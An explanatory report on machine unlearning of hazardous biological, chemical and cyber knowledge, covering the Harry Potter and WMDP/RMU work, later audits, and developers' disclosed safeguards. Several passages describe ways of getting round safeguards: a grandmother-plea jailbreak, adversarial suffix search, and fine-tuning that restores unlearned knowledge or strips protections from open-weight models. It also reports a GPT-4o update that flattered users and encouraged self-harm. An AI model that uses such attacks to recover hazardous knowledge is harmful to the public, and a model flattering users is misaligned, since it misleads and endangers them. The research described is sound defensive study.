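# Why machine unlearning of hazardous knowledge has rarely shipped in flagship AI models

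## What is machine unlearning of hazardous knowledge, and how does it differ from other safeguards?

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. The idea began with privacy. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) recounts that European law gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Safety researchers later applied the idea to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could materially help someone carry out a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, with both harmful and legitimate applications. For example, virology can help both an attacker and a vaccine developer.

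Unlearning is one of several ways to keep a model from helping with an attack. Understanding how it differs from the others requires a rough idea of how a model is made.

### How a language model comes to know things

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. The model stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between these units. Those strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the model makes predictions about text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains this process for policymakers.

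This process doesn't store each fact in a particular place. For example, there is no line an engineer can erase to remove the fact that a virus needs a host cell to reproduce. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that there is no clean way to find one piece of information in a model's parameters and delete it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably respond the way users want. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Post-training then refines the base model,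 for instance by showing it good answers to imitate or by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers do it during post-training, but anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it too. The developer then builds a system around the finished model, with a chat interface, perhaps web access, and often some filters.

### Four safeguards and one mild question

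A student might ask a model how a virus gets its genes into a cell, which any biology textbook explains. A developer worried about bioweapons wants the model to answer this question but not help anyone build a pathogen. Developers have four main ways to try to do both.

**Pretraining data filtering** is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes hazardous documents from the training data before the model is trained on it. A precise filter removes laboratory protocols for reconstructing dangerous viruses but keeps textbook chapters on infection, so the model can answer a student's questions without learning the protocols. If the filter removes the chapters too, the model answers those questions less well.

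In **machine unlearning**, the developer gives a model extra training after pretraining to try to undo the effect of hazardous protocols it has already learned from. This usually requires a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose, and a retain set of texts on which its behaviour should stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping general biology, such as the fact that the mitochondrion is the powerhouse of the cell, and removing expert-level virology, such as reverse genetics, in the expectation that this will also remove actual weapons recipes. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

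How well unlearning works depends a good deal on the choice of texts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a methods paper, uses papers and documents supplied with WMDP as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Such a retain set protects general knowledge but may do less to protect ordinary virology, which shares its vocabulary with the forget set.

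**Refusal training** also happens in post-training, but it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and keep answering harmless ones. The model answers the student but refuses someone who asks for help with a weapon, even though it may well contain the information requested.

**Classifiers** are separate models or small detectors that work while the system is running. They read the user's prompt, the model's output or the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its neurons) and block whatever looks harmful. They let through both the student's question and the model's answer.

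All four safeguards have the same effect on the student when they work. Their differences appear when somebody tries hard to get an answer to a hazardous question.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it changes | Hazardous knowledge afterwards | Weaknesses noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Before pretraining | The training data | Never learned, if the filter caught it | Filtering errors; difficulty at scale |
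| Machine unlearning | After pretraining | The weights | Gone from the weights, or hidden in them | Fragility; side effects on other capabilities |
| Refusal training | Post-training | The weights | Still in the weights | Some attacks still succeed |
| Classifiers | While the system runs | The system around the model | Still in the weights | Extra computation; some attacks still succeed |

Developers can combine these safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach usually called defence-in-depth. A developer may therefore skip unlearning because it thinks the method would add too little to its existing safeguards, even if it sees some value in it.

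### Removing knowledge or suppressing it

The word "unlearning" covers two aims that Bogen and colleagues distinguish. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters. Suppression means making the model less likely to express certain content, whatever its parameters still contain.

A model can retain a fact and still be very unlikely to state it. It can also work out an answer from the rest of its training data, even if that data included no documents on the subject.

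Removal has a clear ideal, which Liu states as a comparison: the unlearned model should be equivalent to, or at least behave like, a model trained on the same data minus the information in question. In symbols, let D be the full training data, F the forget set, and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. An unlearning procedure U should then give

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D \ F)

where the right-hand side is a model trained from scratch on everything except F. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the range of models that each route tends to produce, not between two particular sets of weights. Exact unlearning requires the two ranges to be identical, and approximate unlearning settles for similar behaviour.

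A scheme called SISA offers a fairly simple way to achieve exact unlearning. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their answers. To remove a document's influence, the developer deletes it and retrains only the model whose part contained it. The drawback, Liu notes, is that the most capable models owe much of their ability to training one very large network on all the data at once.

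Researchers often call the alternative, retraining the whole model without F, the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues put that phrase in quotation marks, for reasons that matter a great deal for hazardous knowledge. Retraining is expensive because it discards the original run, and somebody has to decide what goes into F. One can try to list a person's photographs, but "how to synthesise a toxic molecule" is not a set of documents. A high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and a model without any high-school chemistry would be a poor product.

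Even if the removal were perfect, a user could still paste the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to reason about it. Nobody knows beforehand how the retrained model would behave. Liu thinks the model might guess at random, generalise sensibly from neighbouring subjects or be confidently wrong when asked about something it had never read. The person doing the unlearning therefore has to choose which behaviour to aim for.

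So for a large model, the ideal is mostly hypothetical. Training a model from scratch without the forget set amounts to filtering that set out of the training data. Unlearning tries to achieve the same result as perfect filtering, but after training and with little compute.

Researchers disagree about whether existing unlearning methods remove knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language account of Li and colleagues' work, contrasts unlearning with safeguards that only teach a model to suppress or refuse, and claims that unlearning removes the hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Bogen and colleagues think that most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress knowledge, and are closer to alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) than to forgetting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes unlearning algorithms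 as meant to "actively suppress" harmful capabilities.

A low score on a hazardous-knowledge test does not show whether a model has lost the knowledge or can no longer express it. The test measures outputs, and the model may fail the same questions in either case.

Some writers use "unlearning" more broadly to include filters around the model, since filters also suppress outputs. That makes it harder to compare unlearning with classifiers. Restricting the term to changes in the trained model itself keeps the two safeguards separate.

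### Open and closed weights

How a developer releases a model determines what it can do about the model afterward. A closed-weight model stays on machines that the developer controls, and users reach it through the developer's website or programming interface. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download.

With a closed-weight model, the developer can monitor use, block accounts, add patches or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because copies stay on the machines of people who have downloaded it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

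Releasing a model's weights weakens classifiers the most, because a classifier is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats content filters as trivial to disable in this setting. The effects of training-data filtering, unlearning and refusal training are built into the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

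Li and colleagues proposed unlearning to companies that keep their weights closed, even though open-weight developers have fewer alternatives. They argued that such a company can unlearn hazardous knowledge just before serving the model, and can repeat the process if a customer restores the knowledge through a fine-tuning service. An attacker who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model, so the objection that unlearning does not survive further training is much stronger for open-weight releases than for a closed model that offers no fine-tuning.

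### The promise and the puzzle

Safety researchers were drawn to unlearning because of jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training and classifiers both leave the knowledge in the weights, so any new jailbreak could expose it. Li and colleagues argued that unlearned models are inherently safer, because even a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge that has been removed. The Center for AI Safety reported that jailbreaks that easily extracted hazardous knowledge from an ordinary model failed after the researchers applied their unlearning method, a forerunner of the widely used RMU.

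Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning inherently reduces a model's capabilities and that in cybersecurity it may harm defenders as much as attackers. To address this, they proposed serving the unlearned model to the general public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

That plan was fairly concrete, and its natural adopters were the companies that develop flagship models (a flagship is a developer's most capable general model available at the time). Researchers have published many unlearned models since 2023. Yet Casper and colleagues say the developers of leading closed models rely on training interventions, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies. Flagship developers themselves mainly report using refusal training and classifiers.

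The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how companies safeguard their most advanced models, so a company's silence about unlearning does not prove that it never used it. Companies even less often say directly why they decided against unlearning, so most explanations rely on inference.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, propose judging an unlearning method by, among other things, how hard the lost knowledge is to relearn, whether unrelated abilities survive, and how much time and computation the method needs. Each criterion suggests a reason why a developer might stay away:

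- **Recovery:** unlearned knowledge may return after a little further training, in which case the developer has bought less safety than the test scores imply.
- **Lost capability:** unlearning may damage legitimate biology, chemistry or security work that paying customers want the model to do.
- **Engineering cost:** fitting unlearning into the production of a flagship model, and checking the result each time the model changes, may take more work than the benefit justifies.
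- **Preference for other safeguards:** developers may find that refusal training, classifiers or data filtering meet their needs well enough that they would pass over unlearning even if it worked.

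## Which unlearned models have researchers released, and how were they made?

Two projects set the pattern for the unlearned language models that anyone can now download. The first, from October 2023, tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. The second, from March 2024, tried to make several models forget knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Much of the later work on hazardous knowledge uses the second project's test and method.

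### Forgetting Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), both at Microsoft, started from Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had recently released. They were concerned about copyright. In a post announcing the work, they noted claims that Meta had trained the model on a collection of pirated and copyrighted books that included the Potter series and novels by one of the two researchers. The original model continued the bland opening "When Harry went back to school that fall," with a detailed story set in J.K. Rowling's world.

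Eldan and Russinovich found that the obvious way to unlearn a text, penalising the model whenever it predicts the next word correctly, didn't work well for the Harry Potter novels. When Harry says "My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is", which has nothing to do with the books. And if the question is who Harry's best friends are, making "Ron" less likely just makes "Hermione" more likely.

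They wanted a substitute answer for every word of the books, the word a model would have predicted if it had never read them. They called this the generic prediction and combined two tricks to estimate it.

Nobody had a copy of Llama 2 trained without the Harry Potter books, but it was easy to train the model on them further. The researchers did this with 3.1 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), about two-thirds from the novels and the rest from synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The resulting "reinforced" model often brings up Harry Potter with little prompting. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt mentions the series.

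Comparing the two models shows which words depend on the books. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If v_baseline is the list of scores from the original model and v_reinforced is the list from the reinforced one, the generic scores are

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers only those tokens whose scores rose with the extra training. The constant α, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5, controls how much it lowers them. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 7, and the reinforced model scores them at 12 and 7. The generic score for "Ron" is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "her" stays at 7 and now scores higher.

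The formula fails in some cases. If the original model is already almost certain of "Ron", further training hardly raises that word's score, so the formula subtracts little from it. In other passages, the original model may favour "Ron" while the reinforced model favours "Hermione", and the formula then lowers only the score for "Hermione".

The second trick changes the text, which handles many of these cases. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic replacement. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They collected about 1,500 such pairs and swapped the replacements into the books, since a model is less likely to predict that "Jon" studies magic than that "Harry" does. They then ran the original model over the altered text and recorded its predictions.

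Repeated names could make the replacements inconsistent. Training on a sentence such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" would have taught the model to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. The researchers therefore excluded later appearances of a distinctive term in a block of text from the training signal, and lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

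They combined the tricks by using the predictions on the altered text in place of v_baseline in the formula and taking the highest-scoring token at each position as the label. Then they fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on the unaltered books to predict these labels. In one training passage about Hermione and Ron, the model learns to predict "Jack" where the book has "Harry". Where the book has characters pointing their wands, it learns to have them direct their "gaze".

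### What the fine-tuning cost and changed

The final fine-tuning took little compute compared with the more than 184,000 GPU-hours Meta had used to pretrain the model. Microsoft's model card lists 120 training steps and half an hour on four A100 GPUs, or two GPU-hours, although the paper's abstract gives about one. Neither figure appears to include training the reinforced model or calling GPT-4.

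To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 grade the completions. A completion that revealed a name or detail unique to the books counted in full, and one merely typical of their themes counted one-fifth. They also added up the probability the model gave to Potter-specific next words on 30 prompts. The other rows in the table are common tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge.

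| Measure | Original Llama 2 | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 |

The model's familiarity with Harry Potter fell almost to zero, with most of the drop in the first 20 training steps. Its scores on every general test also fell slightly. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next word fell from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

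The researchers needed both techniques. Using only the reinforced model, they couldn't stop the unlearned model from naming Harry's best friends. Using only the replacement terms, they could match the familiarity score, but scores on the general tests fell further (WinoGrande, for example, fell to 0.61).

When asked who Harry Potter is, the finished model makes up an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. It may say, for example, that he is a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich attribute this to Llama 2's existing tendency to invent answers about things it doesn't know. They also found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" appearing in a list of fictional schools.

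The researchers didn't know whether the technique could also remove ideas and concepts found in non-fiction. The novels are full of unusual names, which probably made the job easier, and textbooks have far fewer of them. They also doubted that their own prompts were a sufficient test, so they published the model and invited other people to try to recover the unlearned content.

### The audit

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, took up the invitation. On their run of the familiarity test, the unlearned model scored 77% below the original, a smaller drop than the 98% implied by the scores above. The measure depends on GPT-4's grading, and they may have used a different version of GPT-4. They then looked for ways to extract the knowledge, other ways to measure it, and side effects.

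Prompts alone recovered some of the knowledge of Harry Potter. Two jailbreaks, one of them a plea on behalf of a grandmother who used to read the books aloud, raised familiarity modestly. So did pasting in the opening lines of the first novel or a general summary of the series. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not help much, but this was a weak test because Llama 2 is poor at both languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), however, gives examples in its appendix of questions in Russian that easily drew out facts about Harry Potter after unlearning.

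Lynch and colleagues recovered more of the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series. Its familiarity score then came close to the original Llama 2's on prompts that required knowledge of the whole series.

The most damaging result came from a set of 1,239 trivia questions that Lynch and colleagues built and gave to both models. On short-answer questions, the unlearned model did better than the original. On questions with two options, the gap between the models mostly closed. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score suited the unlearning method too well. Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid words peculiar to the books, and the score counts exactly those words, which a model doesn't need in order to answer "A" or "B".

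They also tested the model with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read an answer from a network's internal activations. On the easier trivia questions, the probes found the right answer in the unlearned model as accurately as in the original. This result fits what Bogen and colleagues call suppression better than it fits removal.

When the auditors instructed the original Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, its familiarity with the subject fell, but not to the unlearned model's level. This suggests that the unlearning was not purely cosmetic. However, it also affected neighbouring subjects. Familiarity fell in four of the five that the auditors tested, with marked losses for English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

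*Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, describes an informal test of the model on the writer's own computer. When asked what a muggle was, the model correctly answered that it was a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books, but wrongly attributed the books to Terry Pratchett.

### WMDP and its proxy questions

Hazardous biology has few distinctive terms like "Quidditch" that a researcher could replace with generic ones. Li and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown that earlier unlearning methods worked on the kind of scientific knowledge attackers could use. There was also no public test for such knowledge. Companies and governments kept their evaluations private, partly because a good list of questions about building weapons would help somebody build one.

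WMDP is an attempt to get around this problem. It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. They worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions the attacker would run into. In biology, they followed the steps from choosing an agent to designing, building and testing it. In cybersecurity, they went from scouting a target to keeping control of it after a break-in, with extra attention to finding and exploiting weaknesses, which is often the hardest part.

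The questions are proxies because they stop short of the most dangerous information. Li and colleagues chose knowledge that stands in one of three relations to it:

- **Precursor:** research on making existing pathogens more transmissible comes before the development of new ones, so a model that loses the first should also lose much of the second.
- **Neighbour:** in chemistry, questions about synthesis or procurement range from harmless to very sensitive, and the benchmark uses ones near the boundary.
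- **Component:** a cyberweapon needs several parts, such as a payload and a way to spread, and the benchmark asks about parts that are mainly offensive.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two further specialists judged whether each biology and chemistry question revealed too much sensitive information. Lawyers also reviewed the benchmark for compliance with US export controls.

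During the screening, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. So scores on the public questions seem to indicate how much of the more sensitive knowledge a model has. But both sets consist of exam questions, and the comparison doesn't show how much less an unlearned model would help someone in a laboratory. Li and colleagues also note that a model may score high and still lack the reasoning to assemble the facts into a plan.

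### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method published with WMDP, alters a model's activations partway through the computation. It does not use the words the model produces, unlike the method Eldan and Russinovich used on Harry Potter, which chose a substitute word for every position in the text.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. RMU trains the model so that these numbers become large and uninformative when it reads hazardous text, and stay as they were when it reads anything else. Later layers then can't make sense of what they receive. Li and colleagues express the two aims as two losses, quantities that training tries to make small:

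L_forget = average over forget texts of (1/n_f) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of (1/n_r) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is a token, and each sum Σ runs over all the tokens in one text.
- n_f and n_r are the numbers of tokens in a forget text and a retain text.
- M_updated(t) is the list of activations for token t at one chosen layer of the model in training.
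- M_frozen(t) is the same list in an untouched copy of the original model.
- u is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to have length one. Li and colleagues draw it once and keep it fixed throughout training.
- c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists.
- α sets how much preserving ordinary behaviour matters relative to forgetting. It has no connection with the α in the Harry Potter formula.

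At the start of training, the two copies are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss has any effect. As training changes the weights, the model's activations on ordinary text drift, and the retain loss pulls them back. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 and c to 6.5.

The researchers needed to change very little of the network. In Zephyr, they computed the losses at layer 7 and updated only the parts of layers 5, 6 and 7 thought to store knowledge. They tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates. In a larger model, Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 updates.

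RMU began as a more elaborate method called CUT, which steered the model's activations on hazardous text in a novice-like direction. Further experiments showed that a random direction worked just as well and that the gain came from making the activations larger.

For forget texts, the researchers used both the biology papers from which they had drawn their questions and passages about offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. They never used the WMDP questions themselves, because they wanted the model to forget a whole subject after training on only a sample of texts about it. They also collected harmless biology and computing texts as retain sets, but RMU did better with Wikitext. The biology and computing texts were so similar to the hazardous ones that training on them risked restoring the forgotten knowledge.

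### What RMU did to Zephyr

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older unlearning methods on Zephyr, then applied RMU to two larger open-weight models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's conversation out of ten. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
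| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

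Random guessing scores about 25, so the fairest comparison is of points above chance. On the biology questions, Zephyr fell from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2, a loss of 84%. On cybersecurity it fell from 19.0 to 3.2, a loss of 83%. On MMLU it lost only 3% of its points above chance. The older methods left much more of the hazardous knowledge and did far more damage elsewhere.

The chemistry questions are a rough check on whether unlearning affected only the targeted subjects. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. Zephyr scored 45.8 on those questions both before and after unlearning. But its accuracy fell sharply on ordinary virology and computer security, which are closer to the targeted subjects.

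Li and colleagues also tried some of the tests that had found remaining knowledge in the Harry Potter model. Linear probes, which Lynch and colleagues had used to find Potter facts intact in that model, did only slightly better than guessing on the RMU models. Li and colleagues then used an automated attack that searches for nonsense characters to add to a prompt so that a model complies. The attack worked on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one A100. But they tried only two prompts, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, so the result doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

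### A proposal for closed models

Li and colleagues unlearned only open-weight models, although their proposal was for companies that keep weights closed. Those companies would reserve the original model for approved users, so they would need a way to vet them. Li and colleagues compared this vetting to the "Know Your Customer" checks that firms use to verify clients, and noted that OpenAI had already given some testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails.

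RMU alters only three layers, so its developers wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In their own test, further training on the cybersecurity texts restored the lost scores. They therefore did not claim that RMU protects an open-weight model against someone prepared to retrain it, but they thought it could stop people from misusing the model as released.

### Sixty-four more checkpoints

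In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology material. They saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights at a given point in training) from each method and published the resulting 64 models as LLM-GAT, so that researchers could test attacks on them. Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

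The table gives the best checkpoint from each method before any attack. The last column is a combined score that is higher when a model loses more hazardous biology knowledge and keeps more of its other abilities.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench (÷10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
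| RMU | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Representation Noising | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

All eight brought the biology score close to chance, and some kept more general ability than RMU did. Gradient Difference, which is related to the reversed training that Eldan and Russinovich rejected, raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The resulting model had a tolerable MMLU score of 0.52, but its MT-Bench score was at or near the minimum of 0.1. Che and colleagues report that this model and the one trained for tamper resistance often struggled to write fluently.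 *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests miss this kind of damage, and recommends also having unlearned models answer in their own words.

### Who made these models, and who uses them

| Release | Makers | Models | Stated purpose | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter (2023) | Two Microsoft researchers | Llama 2, 7B | Proof of concept, research only | Microsoft research licence |
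| RMU models (2024) | Center for AI Safety with academic and industry partners | Zephyr 7B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 47B | Demonstrating the method | MIT, for Zephyr |
| LLM-GAT (2025) | Che and colleagues | 64 versions of Llama 3, 8B | Comparing methods under attack | None stated with the collection |

In all three cases, researchers altered a model that someone else had built and released. They had no product to protect and no paying customers who might miss the lost knowledge. The models' licences vary more than their purposes. Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter* (2023) has a research licence, while the MIT licence on Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU* lets anyone use the model commercially. So at least for Zephyr, the licence is not what kept the model out of products.

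There is little sign that anyone has deployed these unlearned models. In late 2025, the Harry Potter model had 720 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Casper and colleagues reported millions of monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft lists the Harry Potter model in its Azure catalogue, where customers can deploy it, but describes it as a proof of concept for research.

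In mid-2026, the counters in Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on the same site stood at about 25,700 for the question set and 201 for the unlearned Zephyr. The counters for individual LLM-GAT models were in single digits. These numbers seem to be monthly downloads. They don't measure what people do with a model, and a company could run RMU on its own model without downloading anyone else's. Still, they suggest that the WMDP test is used much more widely than the unlearned models.

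Researchers still use these methods. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) repeated Eldan and Russinovich's technique on models of up to 13 billion parameters to look for leaks, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) mainly targeted WMDP and included RMU as one of three representative methods. The models they test have changed less than the rest of the field. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026) tested RMU and four other methods on Llama-3-8B and on Zephyr-7B, which dates from 2023.

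## Has any flagship model shipped with hazardous knowledge unlearned?

Public evidence suggests that probably no flagship model has shipped with hazardous knowledge unlearned. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model it called its most capable, and neither company lists unlearning among that model's protections. When testers removed other safeguards, both models answered hard virology questions far better than human experts do. There is less evidence about other developers, and it is older.

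### What developers disclose

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 goes only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs with extra classifiers that detect topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier fires in the chat apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

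Anthropic treats the underlying model as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The protections it lists against this are real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. These limit access to the model's knowledge or help Anthropic react to misuse, but none of them removes knowledge from the model.

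OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse disallowed biological, chemical and cyber requests and to resist jailbreaks. Classifiers run on the model's internal activations and can pause an answer while a second check determines whether it is harmful. Other monitors scan the conversation, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep probing. Vetted users get more permissive settings.

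For most other developers, the best evidence is a survey that Casper and colleagues published in March 2026. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, picked each one's most downloaded model, and read its technical report or model card. One of the five kinds of open-weight safeguard they looked for was training a model to resist tampering, which none of the ten developers mentioned.

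| Developer | Model | Date | Safeguards disclosed | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Classifiers, fallback to a weaker model, bug bounty, security for the weights | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Access for trusted partners only, security for the weights | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Refusal training, classifiers, account enforcement, vetted access | Not mentioned |
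| OpenAI | gpt-oss | 2025 | Data curation, tests of harmful fine-tuning | Not mentioned |
| Google | Gemma 3 | 2025 | Data curation | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 2025 | Data curation | Not mentioned |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 2025 | Data curation, companion classifier | Not mentioned |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano | 2025 | Data curation, companion classifier | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 2025 | Data curation, companion classifier | Not mentioned |
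| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | None of the five kinds | Not mentioned |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE Deep | 2025 | None of the five kinds | Not mentioned |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5 | 2025 | None of the five kinds | Not mentioned |
| GSAI-ML | LLaDA-8B | 2025 | None of the five kinds | Not mentioned |

The Claude rows come from Anthropic's account of training, safeguards, and chemical and biological risk. The Astra row comes from OpenAI's sections on training data, jailbreaks and its preparedness for severe harms. The other rows come from Casper and colleagues. Their five kinds of safeguard don't include ordinary refusal training, so a developer with "none" may still have used it. "Not mentioned" strictly refers to tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues discuss unlearning under the same heading, but a developer could in principle report unlearning without claiming that it resists tampering.

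Popular models are also not always flagships. Gemma 3 is Google's open-weight family, but its flagship Gemini models are closed. The ten include nothing from Meta, xAI, Amazon or Mistral, and the download counts stop in October 2025. So the survey supports a claim about widely used open-weight models of 2025, but not about those four companies' practice.

### How much silence shows

Casper and colleagues warn that developers may use a safeguard without mentioning it. They offer three possible explanations for the gaps in their table: developers aren't using these methods widely, developers are using them without documenting it, or good methods don't exist yet.

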